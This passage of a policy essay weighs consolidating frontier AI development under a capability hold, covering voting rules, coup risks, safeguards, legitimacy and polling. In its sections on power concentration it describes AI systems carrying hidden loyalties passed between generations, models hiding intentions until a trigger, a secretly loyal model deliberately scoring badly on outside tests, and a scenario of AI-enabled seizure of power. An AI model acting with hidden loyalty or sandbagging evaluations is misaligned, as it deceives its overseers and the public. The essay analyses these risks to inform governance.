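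The AI Futures Project's Plan A also depends on people reading evidence correctly. Inspectors can count chips, but someone has to decide whether a discrepancy is a bookkeeping error or a covert project, and whether a safety case is sound. One criticism is that the plan specifies its instruments in detail but leaves these judgements to people under extraordinary pressure. The plan's own list of possible failures supports this criticism. It includes regulators deferring too much to companies, officials approving safety cases because they want the project to succeed, and a leader deciding to scale and daring everyone else to respond.

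The threat to destroy compute may deter deliberate cheating whatever the leaders' character, but it doesn't stop an honest official from choosing the most convenient reading of ambiguous data. Voting rules seem more promising than the code of conduct that some people want leaders to adopt in advance, because the rules can work even when the people applying them are fooling themselves.

### Rules for stopping and restarting

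It makes sense to let a minority stop the project and require a large majority to restart it, because a wrongful stop of a few weeks uses up only a small part of a six-month lead, while a wrongful restart could be impossible to undo. If any two of five board members can stop a run, then at the earlier 10% error rate the board would fail to stop a dangerous run 0.05% of the time and would stop a safe one 8% of the time. With quarterly votes, that is about one needless stop every three years.

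Letting consortium members block a restart gives great power to those who want to obstruct, such as a member with a secret project of its own. Any member that blocks one should at least have to state what evidence would change its mind, so that the project can look for it.

Nuclear launch procedures offer a stricter model, in which two people must act together. The American Thor missiles stationed in Britain from 1959 to 1963 could be launched only if a British officer and an American officer turned separate keys, so either government could prevent a launch. American missile crews also turn two keys, but the president alone decides whether to launch, and the crews check only that the order is genuine. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major in missile training, asked how a crew could know that the order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off missile duty and later discharged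 him.

A two-key rule, like the one used for missile launches, is a check on the decision only if both key holders may refuse. For an AI project, the second key should belong to someone the first holder can't dismiss, such as a board member with a fixed term or an allied government. A missile launch takes minutes, but a large training run takes weeks or months, so a key holder could also withdraw consent during the run.

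Outside evaluators address the errors that members share, which no voting rule can fix. In the earlier example, where half of each member's error came from misleading evidence, a majority of five wrongly restarted the project 5.1% of the time. Requiring unanimity only reduced this to 5.0%. If evaluators with their own access and tools caught half of the misleading evidence, the majority's rate would fall to 2.6%. The evaluators should not depend on the project's own AI systems for their analysis, and the project's director should not choose them. Anthropic's arrangement partly meets the last condition because the trust must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

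An expiry date guards against a hold that nobody ever ends, but if the decision-makers deadlock, the hold ends whether or not it is safe to resume. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would instead halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk. If the decision-makers never agree that this condition has been met, the halt becomes permanent.

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. President Eisenhower let the American commitment expire at the end of 1959 and declared the country free to resume, though it did not do so at once. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

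Congress wrote a more careful rule for nuclear testing in 1992. It stopped American tests for nine months, allowed a few more for limited purposes until September 1996, and banned them after that unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the pause instead of using the permitted tests, and the United States carried out no nuclear tests over the next three decades. The law specified in advance that a foreign test, which another government couldn't easily hide, would justify resuming.

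A law on capability could similarly name a rival's verified breach of the limit, or a safety case that independent evaluators had accepted, as grounds for resuming. It could also require the board to vote every three months on whether to resume, with the hold continuing unless the vote passed. To prevent an overcautious board from keeping the hold forever, the arrangement could lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

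## How consolidation concentrates power, and what could limit it

Voting rules and expiry dates restrain a project only while its leaders still have to obey the law. The fifth premise of the case for consolidation is that the power it concentrates is tolerable. This premise depends on whether the leaders of a project with the world's strongest AI could escape such rules, and on how much easier that would be for them than for the heads of several competing companies.

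The fullest study of the danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They ask how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They consider AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, which was far beyond the systems of 2025. They think the risk would be serious even if several companies were developing such AI, and significantly higher with a single project.

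### What one project has that several do not

Companies with similar systems sell their best ones because a rival would otherwise take their customers. A single project would not have that pressure, so everyone else would probably get weaker systems, and get them later. Access could also narrow inside the project. Its executives, or the officials above them, could demand unrestricted versions on grounds of productivity or national security. Once AI systems do the research, few other people would need to use the strongest models.

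A Chinese developer reportedly matched Claude Mythos's skill at building exploits within months, which shows how competition ends exclusive access. If a ban had stopped all competitors, Anthropic would have kept its advantage for as long as the ban lasted.

A single project would also leave fewer outsiders able to expose abuses. Forethought warns of one such abuse, a secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users while working for someone else. Rival developers have the skill to find a secret loyalty and a reason to publicise it. With only one project, nearly everyone with that skill would work for it, and the AI systems they used to search for a secret loyalty might share it.

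The project would also be closer to the head of government. Forethought's essay on a single Western project points out that a president can follow one project far more closely than a dozen. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the state would become less able to restrain each other. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that a government can monitor a company that is becoming dangerously powerful and take it over by force, but cannot act as an outsider when the project is its own. In June 2026 a single order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models. Within the United States, only Congress or a court could issue that order to the president's own project, and both work slowly.

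Finally, AI workers could replace people who might refuse orders. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom leak, resign or disobey. A plot that needs fewer people is also more likely to stay secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each person involved has a 10% chance of exposing the plot. If it needs 20 people, it stays secret 12% of the time. If AI systems do most of the work and it needs only three, it stays secret 73% of the time. Employees would also be the ones to expose a hidden training run, so replacing them weakens a capability hold as well.

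Power can also change people who never planned to abuse it. Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts the owner. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people mostly behave well because they depend on others with roughly equal power. The leaders of a dominant project would no longer face that pressure, and the project would attract people who want to rule. Having several projects instead of one would help, though they might collude.

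The essay is deliberately one-sided, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that centralising may be the best available option. But the worry that people could do terrible things while telling themselves they were making the world safer applies particularly to a hold. Its leaders could describe secrecy, a ban on competitors and the monitoring of researchers as safety measures, and they would often be right.

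### Routes to a seizure of power

Forethought describes four routes that use military AI and a fifth that works through ordinary politics.

| Route | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient forces | A head of state orders military AI to seize power, and it complies | Widespread autonomous weapons that put one person's orders above the law |
| Secret loyalty | An AI developer plants a loyalty that survives the military's tests, then calls on it | Widespread autonomous weapons and an AI project with few people watching |
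| Hacking | Attackers disable some military systems and take over others | Widespread autonomous weapons and far better hacking than the defenders have |
| Secret build-up | AI designs new weapons and robots manufacture them without human workers | A huge lead in military research, and automated factories |
| Erosion of democracy | A leader uses AI to win elections, watch opponents and prosecute them selectively | Exclusive access to AI strategists, or loyal AI in government offices |

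One of the report's invented scenarios combines several of these. In 2030 the United States merges all frontier development into a single project, and its director gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has the systems plant a loyalty to him in the next generation, and each generation passes it on. The project is so far ahead that no outside tester can detect this loyalty. The armed forces then adopt the systems, and when the president escalates a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House.

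A coup would not require a fully automated army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, because the plotters stopped other forces from intervening. But most of those coups happened outside established democracies, and the military routes to an AI-enabled coup depend on weapons that armed forces have not yet adopted on the necessary scale.

Some of the steps have better evidence. Researchers have trained models that hide their intentions until a trigger appears. In 2025, however, planting a loyalty in a major commercial model would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that Mythos has already reduced the number of people needed to disrupt important digital systems at a critical moment. That is plausible, but disrupting a bank or a power grid is very different from controlling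 an army.

The erosion of democracy requires the least new technology, so it could come first. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers against opponents. Income from AI could also weaken voters. Governments that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable because they depend less on taxing their citizens, and the same could happen to a state that owned its only frontier developer.

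### What a hold changes

A hold makes most of these routes harder by limiting how capable the strongest systems become. Hacking an army or secretly designing a new one takes AI well beyond human experts, and a hold near automated AI research could stop short of that. It also gives auditors time to learn how to find secret loyalties and legislatures time to write rules for military AI. Carlsmith makes a similar argument about preparing checks and balances in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), company executives may face unprecedented temptation to plant loyalties during sudden jumps in capability. A hold postpones those jumps.

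Forethought expects automated AI research to make it much easier to plant secret loyalties in AI systems, because an executive could have AI do the work without any human colleague seeing it. Holding capability at the level people want would stop AI development just as this danger begins. It would also limit how capable each system is, but not how many copies run. The report estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain, and chips freed from training could run still more.

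The project would also keep its exclusive access for longer. The American lead over China is about six months, so a company's sole access to a new capability might last about that long. A three-year hold with a ban on competitors could extend that access to three years. If the people in charge had a 4% yearly chance of using their exclusive access to seize power, the total chance over the period of access would rise from 2% to 12%.

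But the project could end exclusive access without rivals, by giving everyone else its best model. It could do this during a hold because existing systems stay in use, and nothing newer would replace the shared model. This choice matters more during a hold than in a race, when a shared model is out of date within months.

All of this assumes that the project really stops. If it trains stronger models in secret, it gains more than it would in a race, because everyone who obeys the limit has stopped advancing. A year of hidden progress at the old pace would put it a year ahead of every other developer, twice the present American lead over China. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately score badly on outsiders' tests. Inspectors might notice a very large training run, but if the government owns the project, it also employs the domestic inspectors.

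Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains why a hold tends to concentrate AI development. Inside one country, a regulator can approve or refuse new models without building any, as aviation regulators certify aircraft. Rival countries have no neutral body that they would all trust with their secret methods. If they want to approve stronger models together, they may have to either share everything, which leads towards one joint project, or let one country decide for the rest. The pressure to concentrate is weaker during a plain freeze, when nobody has new models to approve, and returns when it is time to restart.

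Keeping companies separate doesn't remove the risk of concentrated power either. To be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary", worse than what they would need to track chips. Critics of consolidation who propose a strict regulator instead have to account for the risks of that surveillance too.

### What would stop a project from ignoring its limits

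Forethought recommends that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help anyone give an AI a secret loyalty or get round the project's security. It also recommends that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers. Armed forces could not do that if there were only one project.

To enforce the rules, outside auditors would examine training data and code as well as finished models. Separate teams would control different stages of development, and the project would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that later tampering would show. Security rules would have to apply to the chief executive as well as junior staff.

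The people these measures restrain could remove them. In its essay on a single Western project, Forethought found no plan that seemed nearly robust enough to stop a powerful project from ignoring its checks. Competing companies have to share their systems, whereas a single project would do so only because a policy required it.

The coup report argues that even safeguards a leader could remove would prevent some attempts to seize power, because some leaders would try only if an easy opportunity arose. Other safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a company and the state, would be hard for one person to remove. The argument is persuasive about opportunists, but these safeguards offer little protection against a determined leader who controls both the company and the state.

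The proposed limits on a single project hold up best when someone outside already has something that the project cannot take back.

One proposal is to license many companies to adapt and sell the project's model. Far more people would then have strong AI, and more of them would have a reason to complain about abuse. But the project could withdraw licences, favour loyal firms or quietly supply worse answers. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski describes how Anthropic adopted a policy in 2026 that could silently degrade answers to people who seemed to be training competing systems, then reversed it after criticism. Customers of a sole supplier would have no other frontier model to compare its answers with.

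Licensed companies would be much better protected if they held the model's weights. The project could not withdraw the weights, which would stay up to date as long as the hold was genuine. But more copies would make theft more likely. If ten companies each had an independent 10% chance of having their copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 65%. As a compromise, Forethought suggests that a leading developer could be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

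A stricter design would limit the project to pre-training models, testing them for catastrophic risks, and doing whatever further training those tasks required. More than five companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access. The project could not lobby or try to influence public opinion, and because it could not sell services, it would have no monopoly profits to spend on politics.

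The training-only project would still control the model underneath everyone's products. It would also need strong AI research agents for its own work, which a leader could use to plant a hidden loyalty in the model. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that hidden behaviour can survive later safety training, so the companies' own adaptations might not remove it. The chips that train a model can also run huge numbers of copies of it, so outsiders would need to check how the project used its chips.

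A hold makes the training-only design easier to enforce, because a project with no frontier model to train doesn't need its largest clusters. The government could lease them to the licensed companies and to outside safety researchers until the restart. The project would then lack the chips to run a large private AI workforce or a secret training run, and would have to ask for them back before resuming. This is a stronger safeguard than a promise not to misuse the chips, but it depends on the government being willing to weaken its own project temporarily.

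Publishing research is harder to reverse. The project could stop publishing, but people would notice, and it could not erase what they had already read. Outsiders would learn what to look for, and could rebuild the project's methods if its leaders abused them. But published training methods would also help covert projects break the hold. The project could instead publish the rules it trains its models to follow, its audit results and a record of who uses its compute. Forethought proposes showing the sensitive versions to many employees, independent auditors and legislators from every major party.

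Outsiders also need enough compute to use what they learn. Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by public and charitable money, with frontier-scale compute and access to the best models, so that scientists can work near the frontier without joining a company. Such a commons would weaken the project's monopoly on expertise, but it would be one more organisation able to break the hold on capability, so inspectors would have to cover it too.

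Forethought wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments to oversee the project, and the legislature to approve appointments to and dismissals from top positions. Congress could also refuse to fund it. These powers depend on legislators knowing what the project is doing, which secrecy makes harder.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that American policy is moving in the wrong direction on concentration of power. A 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity gives the National Security Agency a central role in deciding which models count as a security matter. Once the important information is secret, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions. Leicht wants to keep civilian agencies involved, protect whistleblowers, and have Congress pass at least a minimal law soon.

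Leicht also wants evaluators outside government who are better at testing AI than the intelligence agencies, which would remove the argument for leaving everything to those agencies. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, for example, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined what had gone wrong. But a government project could refuse to let them in, and Leicht expects such measures to soften, but not prevent, a shift of power to the security services.

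Other countries are harder for a president to dismiss. Forethought thinks they could threaten to withhold parts that chipmakers need, or even to go to war, to get access to a national project's weights. In a consortium, those countries would be members and could oppose another member that turns authoritarian. But a consortium that includes the whole chip supply chain has little to fear from outsiders, so nearly all the protection has to come from members' ability to block each other.

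### The power that companies already have

A supporter of consolidation can reply that a few companies already have this kind of power. Konwinski argues that a handful of them decide who can work at the frontier and which research to permit, and that their leaders' good intentions are no substitute for a system of government. Through Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gave selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access to Mythos so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* treats this as a useful precedent for defence, but points out that one company chose who could defend themselves, without any agreed criteria.

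Forethought also gives reasons to prefer a government to a company. Corporate governance was not designed to handle political power, and a company's most powerful AI would by default answer to its chief executive or largest shareholders. Democratic governments have more legitimacy and more experience limiting rulers. Forethought also expects a government to take over, perhaps hastily, any company that gets close to such power.

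That is a good argument for public control of a dominant developer, but a poor reason to create one. Today's companies have rivals that catch up and a government that can order them to stop. A private merger removes many of those rivals. A national project does too, and it also removes the separation between the developer and the government that should restrain it.

The reply becomes much stronger if one company is going to pull far ahead anyway. Forethought says this might happen because training costs keep rising, and because the first company to automate AI research might improve its models so quickly that nobody could catch up. The choice would then be between a private monopoly and a public one. A hold that every developer observed would make such a lead less likely, because the leading company could not use its automated researchers to build stronger models.

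### Whether losing control to AI is the greater danger

Many supporters of a hold accept these risks because they fear losing control of AI more. Carlsmith argues that anyone who admits slowing down might be humanity's only way to survive, but still refuses to do it, is in effect planning to die if that turns out to be true. Yet Carlsmith's main worry about slowing down is that it could concentrate power. Carlsmith thinks the available ways of holding could be worse than going ahead despite a significant risk of misalignment.

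People who study human takeover and AI takeover disagree about which is worse. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson treated coups as a risk that could be about as important as misalignment. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* goes further, arguing that future AI may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would. The essay allows that heavier training for economically useful work could make future systems less kind than current ones. A commenter on the forum copy of the essay thought human takeover was probably the better outcome.

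A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who use AI to seize power must trust it to do the work and can't easily use other people to control it, which makes it much easier for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. If so, a project that raises the risk of a coup also raises the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, which consolidation was meant to reduce.

Eli Lifland's estimates for the AI Futures Project's plans allow a rough comparison between the risk of an AI takeover and the risk of people using AI to seize power. He gives the plan that merges the American laboratories a 50% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, compared with 72% for a joint slowdown with China and 25% to 45% for three other plans. Suppose there is a 5% chance that people use AI to seize power if companies stay separate and AI does not take over. The table shows how high that chance could be for a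 merged project before the alternative became better.

| Alternative | A human seizure is as bad as an AI takeover | A human seizure is half as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Joint slowdown with China | Alternative always better | Alternative always better |
| Regulating separate companies | 14.5% | 24.5% |
| Leading company spends its lead | 24% | 44% |
| Racing | 52.5% | Merged project always better |

These thresholds are no more reliable than Lifland's guesses, and the merged plan includes sabotage of China's programme, so merging may account for only part of its 50%. The comparison still shows what the disagreement is about. Supporters of consolidation have to believe that the realistic alternative is close to a race, or that limits on the project would work well enough to keep the chance of a seizure of power low. Opponents have to believe that regulation or a deal with China is achievable,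 or that nobody could hold the leaders of a single project to its rules.

Consolidation also affects how long a hold should last. Carlsmith estimates that an ideal pause is worth continuing as long as each year cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, enough to outweigh the other dangers people face while they wait. If a consolidated project added a 2% yearly chance of a seizure of power, and that were as bad as an AI takeover, each year would have to cut the risk by at least 2.1 to 3 points. The first year or two of safety research might achieve that, since researchers would start with the easiest problems. Later years probably would not, so a consolidated hold should be shorter than one that leaves the companies separate.

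## Whether a consolidated hold would be accepted as legitimate

A consolidated project would have to restrain people who never chose its leaders, including rival researchers, customers and most of the world's governments. Their obedience would depend partly on force and partly on legitimacy, meaning whether they accepted the project's right to give orders. Whether rulers deserve to be obeyed is a separate moral question, and people can accept rulers who don't deserve obedience or reject rulers who do.

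People accept a rule for different reasons. They may have consented to it, directly or through a government they elected. They may think whoever made it followed a fair procedure, letting them speak, giving reasons they could examine and treating everyone alike. Or they may see good results. Voters don't elect central bankers, for example, but many people accept their decisions as long as prices stay stable.

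### Why acceptance matters for enforcement

In the 1980s the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police, the courts and their own conduct. Those who thought the authorities legitimate were more likely to obey everyday laws, after allowing for how likely they thought punishment was. The finding may not apply to AI companies, because a company that expects a decisive advantage has much more to gain from cheating than a driver who parks illegally. The finding is more relevant to the companies' staff, who may be the only people able to report a hidden training run.

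Suppose a forbidden run needs 50 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 64%. If the staff resent the hold and each person's chance falls to 0.5%, the overall chance falls to 22%.

People who reject an authority can leave or build a rival. Britain built its own bomb after the United States cut off nuclear cooperation, and American conditions on satellite launches pushed France towards developing the Ariane rocket. Researchers who thought a merged company was hoarding power would probably be quicker to found a competitor.

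How much a rejection harms the hold depends on who rejects it. In a six-month hold, the most important parties are the staff and owners of frontier developers, the American and Chinese governments, and the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them. Acceptance by other countries matters morally however long the hold lasts, but it matters practically only if the hold lasts many years.

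### Consent, procedure and results under each structure

The four forms of consolidation and coordination differ most in who agrees to them. The population shares below are approximate and include everyone a government rules, whether or not it faces elections.

| Structure | Who agrees | Share of world population | Main procedural weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | The companies' owners | Negligible | Private decisions, with no duty to explain them |
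| American national project | One government | 4% | Secrecy, and the president's control |
| Deal between the United States and China | Two governments | 21% | No neutral party to settle disputes |
| Consortium of Forethought's nine founders | Nine governments | 9% | One member holds most of the votes |
| The same consortium with China | Ten governments | 26% | The same, unless China wins better terms |

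A merger has the weakest claim to consent. Shareholders can agree to combine their companies, but they can't agree on behalf of anyone else, and at Anthropic the founders would probably decide through their special share.

Voters can remove the government that runs a national project. No one else in the table's first three rows has that power, and these voters are a small minority of the people the project would affect. China's agreement to a deal would not show that Chinese citizens consented. A consortium has the backing of more governments than a two-party deal but represents fewer people unless China joins.

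A hold with weak consent would have trouble gaining legitimacy through good results, because its main result would be that a disaster doesn't happen. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that might misread the new year's date. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. The downsides of a hold, such as slower medical research and lower share prices, would be much easier to see than the disaster it prevented.

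### Whether safety talk protects the leading companies

The most common objection in 2026 was that AI companies use safety to protect their position. It came from opposite political camps, with the Trump administration making its "moat-digging" remark and Hanley and Rao writing in the *Washington Monthly*. But Hanley and Rao also set out how to structure safety talks between the companies in the meantime, so they object to the antitrust exemption, not the talks.

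In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) advised readers to treat the chief executives' warnings as misdirection. He complained that the executives describe a threat to humanity's existence as if they were only witnesses to it and someone else should prevent it. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they are investing so much.

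In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 American adults, 43% said the rules AI companies had proposed mainly served the companies by favouring established players and blocking competition. Only 9% said the rules mainly protected the public, 15% thought the two motives were equal, and 33% weren't sure.

A rule isn't bad just because a company supports it for selfish reasons, though a company that benefits from a rule is a poor choice to write it. DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that damage the ozone layer, supported international limits on them in 1986 while it was working on substitutes. The Montreal Protocol followed a year later and has ended nearly all production of those gases.

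Critics suspect that the leading companies want a hold because it would protect them from competition. This objection is weaker if newcomers may train models up to the limit, because the leaders then lose their advantage as others catch up. But if the leaders merge and the government bans everyone else from frontier training, they get that protection. The objection is therefore much stronger against consolidation than against a hold that binds separate companies.

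### What Americans tell pollsters

Two surveys asked almost the same question about the pace of AI development seven months apart. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives the February figures, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives the September figures, from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) covers a pause. Verasight's questions address government control, as does *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), published by the technology-policy think tank ITIF.

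| Poll (all 2026) | Adults asked | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | US sample | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Labow, 24–28 September | 2,140 | The same, about AI technology in the United States | 64% too quickly, about a quarter right pace, 8% too slowly |
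| Just Capital, 18 August | 1,000 | Pause or slow development so that each model release could get more careful evaluation? | 72% support |
| Verasight, 18–19 June | 1,690 | Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes? | 49% government, 15% AI companies, 35% not sure |
| Verasight, 18–19 June | 1,690 | Let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk? | 81% support |
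| ITIF, 25 February | 1,976 | Use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply? | 35% support, 45% oppose |

Opinion on the pace of AI development hardly changed between February and September, although OpenAI's models attacked outside companies in July. The finding that 72% support a pause is less reliable, because Just Capital did not use a random sample and its question included a good reason for pausing. In the same survey, 40% said that losing American technological or military dominance would be a major problem if development paused.

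A capability hold is also hard to place on these scales, because it stops the frontier from advancing while people go on using AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A pollster could probably get different answers by describing a hold as a slowdown or as a stop.

Judging by the last two rows of the table, people seem much more willing to give the government a defined power than to let it use emergency laws, which matters for a government considering the Defense Production Act. But ITIF asked during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when the government wanted fewer limits on how it could use AI. Some people who opposed emergency powers in that context might accept them for a safety purpose.

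Public ownership is more popular than the debate in Washington suggests. In Verasight polling on Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to put half of AI companies' stock in a public fund, support was 69% among people told only that a senator had proposed it and 64% among those told his name. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) argues that public models could serve democratic values instead of profit. Support for either proposal is not a mandate for a single frontier project, since the senator's bill would leave the companies separate and a publicly owned company could still compete with others.

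There is no similar agreement about who should be in charge. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 28% wanted the industry to oversee AI, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Just Capital's respondents were similarly divided. A federal agency like the one that approves medicines came first, with 23%, and an international board of industry experts got 13%. In September, 39% told the Associated Press and NORC that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling it.

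Trump has resisted a slowdown because of China, yet slightly fewer than half of the adults in that poll thought competing with China should be a high priority. A president who ordered a hold could claim public support for slowing down, but would have trouble claiming it for running the only project. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) found voters split on international control, with 51% for coordinating with other countries on AI and 49% for acting independently. These polls are all American, but a hold would also bind people in other countries.

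### Secrecy and countries without a vote

A secret project fails the test of fair procedure almost by definition, because outsiders can't examine its reasons. The administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models already has this problem, and a national project would have it on a larger scale. Some secrecy about methods is unavoidable, but the project could publish the size of the capability limit, the votes to keep or lift it, and the voters' names without helping anyone steal its technology.

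Inspection would also reduce privacy for people outside the project. Under the AI Futures Project's plan for a deal with China, only chips equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100s worldwide could serve consumers with a firm promise not to store their conversations. Up to 100 million H100-equivalents could run under a weaker, probabilistic promise, and far more with no promise at all. Citizens might accept this for a year but not for a decade.

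The same plan lets governments ban dangerous training methods when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, agree. A critic contrasted this with the World Trade Organization, whose procedures for settling disputes were meant to produce different results than raw power would. The critic also doubted that the United States or China would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

One commenter on that critique thought that any plan that avoids concentrating power has a nearly identical version that concentrates it in the hands of whoever carries it out, and that they would always prefer that version. China and the United States could, for example, keep the inspections and drop the promises about privacy. This is a serious worry, but it assumes that the powerful need nothing from anyone else. When they need weaker countries to sign an agreement, those countries can sometimes negotiate better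 terms.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a two-tier order

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two classes and has survived for more than half a century. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because only they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and agrees to admit inspectors. In return, members have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and all of them, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

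Almost every country accepted the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members counting North Korea, whose withdrawal is legally disputed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. This is only partly because of the treaty, since American and Soviet protection also left many allies with less need for a bomb.

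The exceptions show what states do when they reject such an order:

- India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India objected to the two classes, tested a device in 1974 and tested again in 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Israel almost certainly has nuclear weapons but has never confirmed it.
- North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
- Iraq stayed a member and ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991.

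Loyal members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty complain mainly about disarmament, for which the treaty sets no target number or deadline. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states has disarmed. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that countries must both pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations. The treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

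Only North Korea has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most members benefit from their neighbours' promises not to build nuclear weapons, even if the five recognised nuclear-weapon states break their own promise to disarm. Members can therefore resent the treaty and still want it to continue.

A capability hold would be fairer than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the leaders would obey the same limit as everyone else. A consortium with a ban on outsiders would be closer to the treaty, since its members could resume training while other countries stayed bound. A hold could also tolerate fewer exceptions. One capable outsider could end it, while the treaty has survived four nuclear-armed states outside it. The treaty also gained acceptance slowly, with France and China joining only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect.

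### Ways to make a hold more acceptable

The easiest remedy is for governments to publish the limit, the criteria for lifting it and any expiry date, which they could do from the first day. This would avoid the vagueness that has caused so much resentment over disarmament, and it would let critics check whether the limit favored the leading companies. It would not help much if the evidence stayed secret, so outside evaluators would have to report publicly at least on whether the criteria had been met.

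Several consortium proposals include shared benefits, and members would give up little by sharing them during a hold. Excluded countries could get the best permitted models at the same time and price as members, though they could also use those models to catch up. Shared benefits also don't satisfy a government that objects to its lower status. India wanted nuclear technology, but it refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered that technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons.

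A seat for excluded states would answer that complaint better. On the project's own board they might obstruct a restart or leak secrets, but on the inspection body they could help judge violations without controlling development. The International Atomic Energy Agency works roughly this way. Its board has 35 members, most of them from countries without nuclear weapons, and in 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. A verdict like that is harder to dismiss as the great powers' own. Washington and Beijing would probably concede a seat on the inspection body more readily than a deciding vote on the limit.

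Inside a democracy, legislative approval is the closest thing to consent, and it may also make a hold last longer. President Obama did not submit the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, so President Trump could leave it on his own in 2018. But approval does not guarantee that a commitment will last. The Senate approved the 1987 missile treaty with Moscow by 93 votes to 5, and the United States still withdrew in 2019.

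Legitimacy also depends on how a hold is approved. Gold reported that senators sought an antitrust exemption for AI companies through the annual defence bill, which is politically risky for most members of Congress to oppose. A hold passed the same way would be lawful, but its opponents could fairly say that nobody had debated it. If an emergency left no time for debate, a president could order a short hold that expired after, say, 90 days unless both houses voted separately to continue it.
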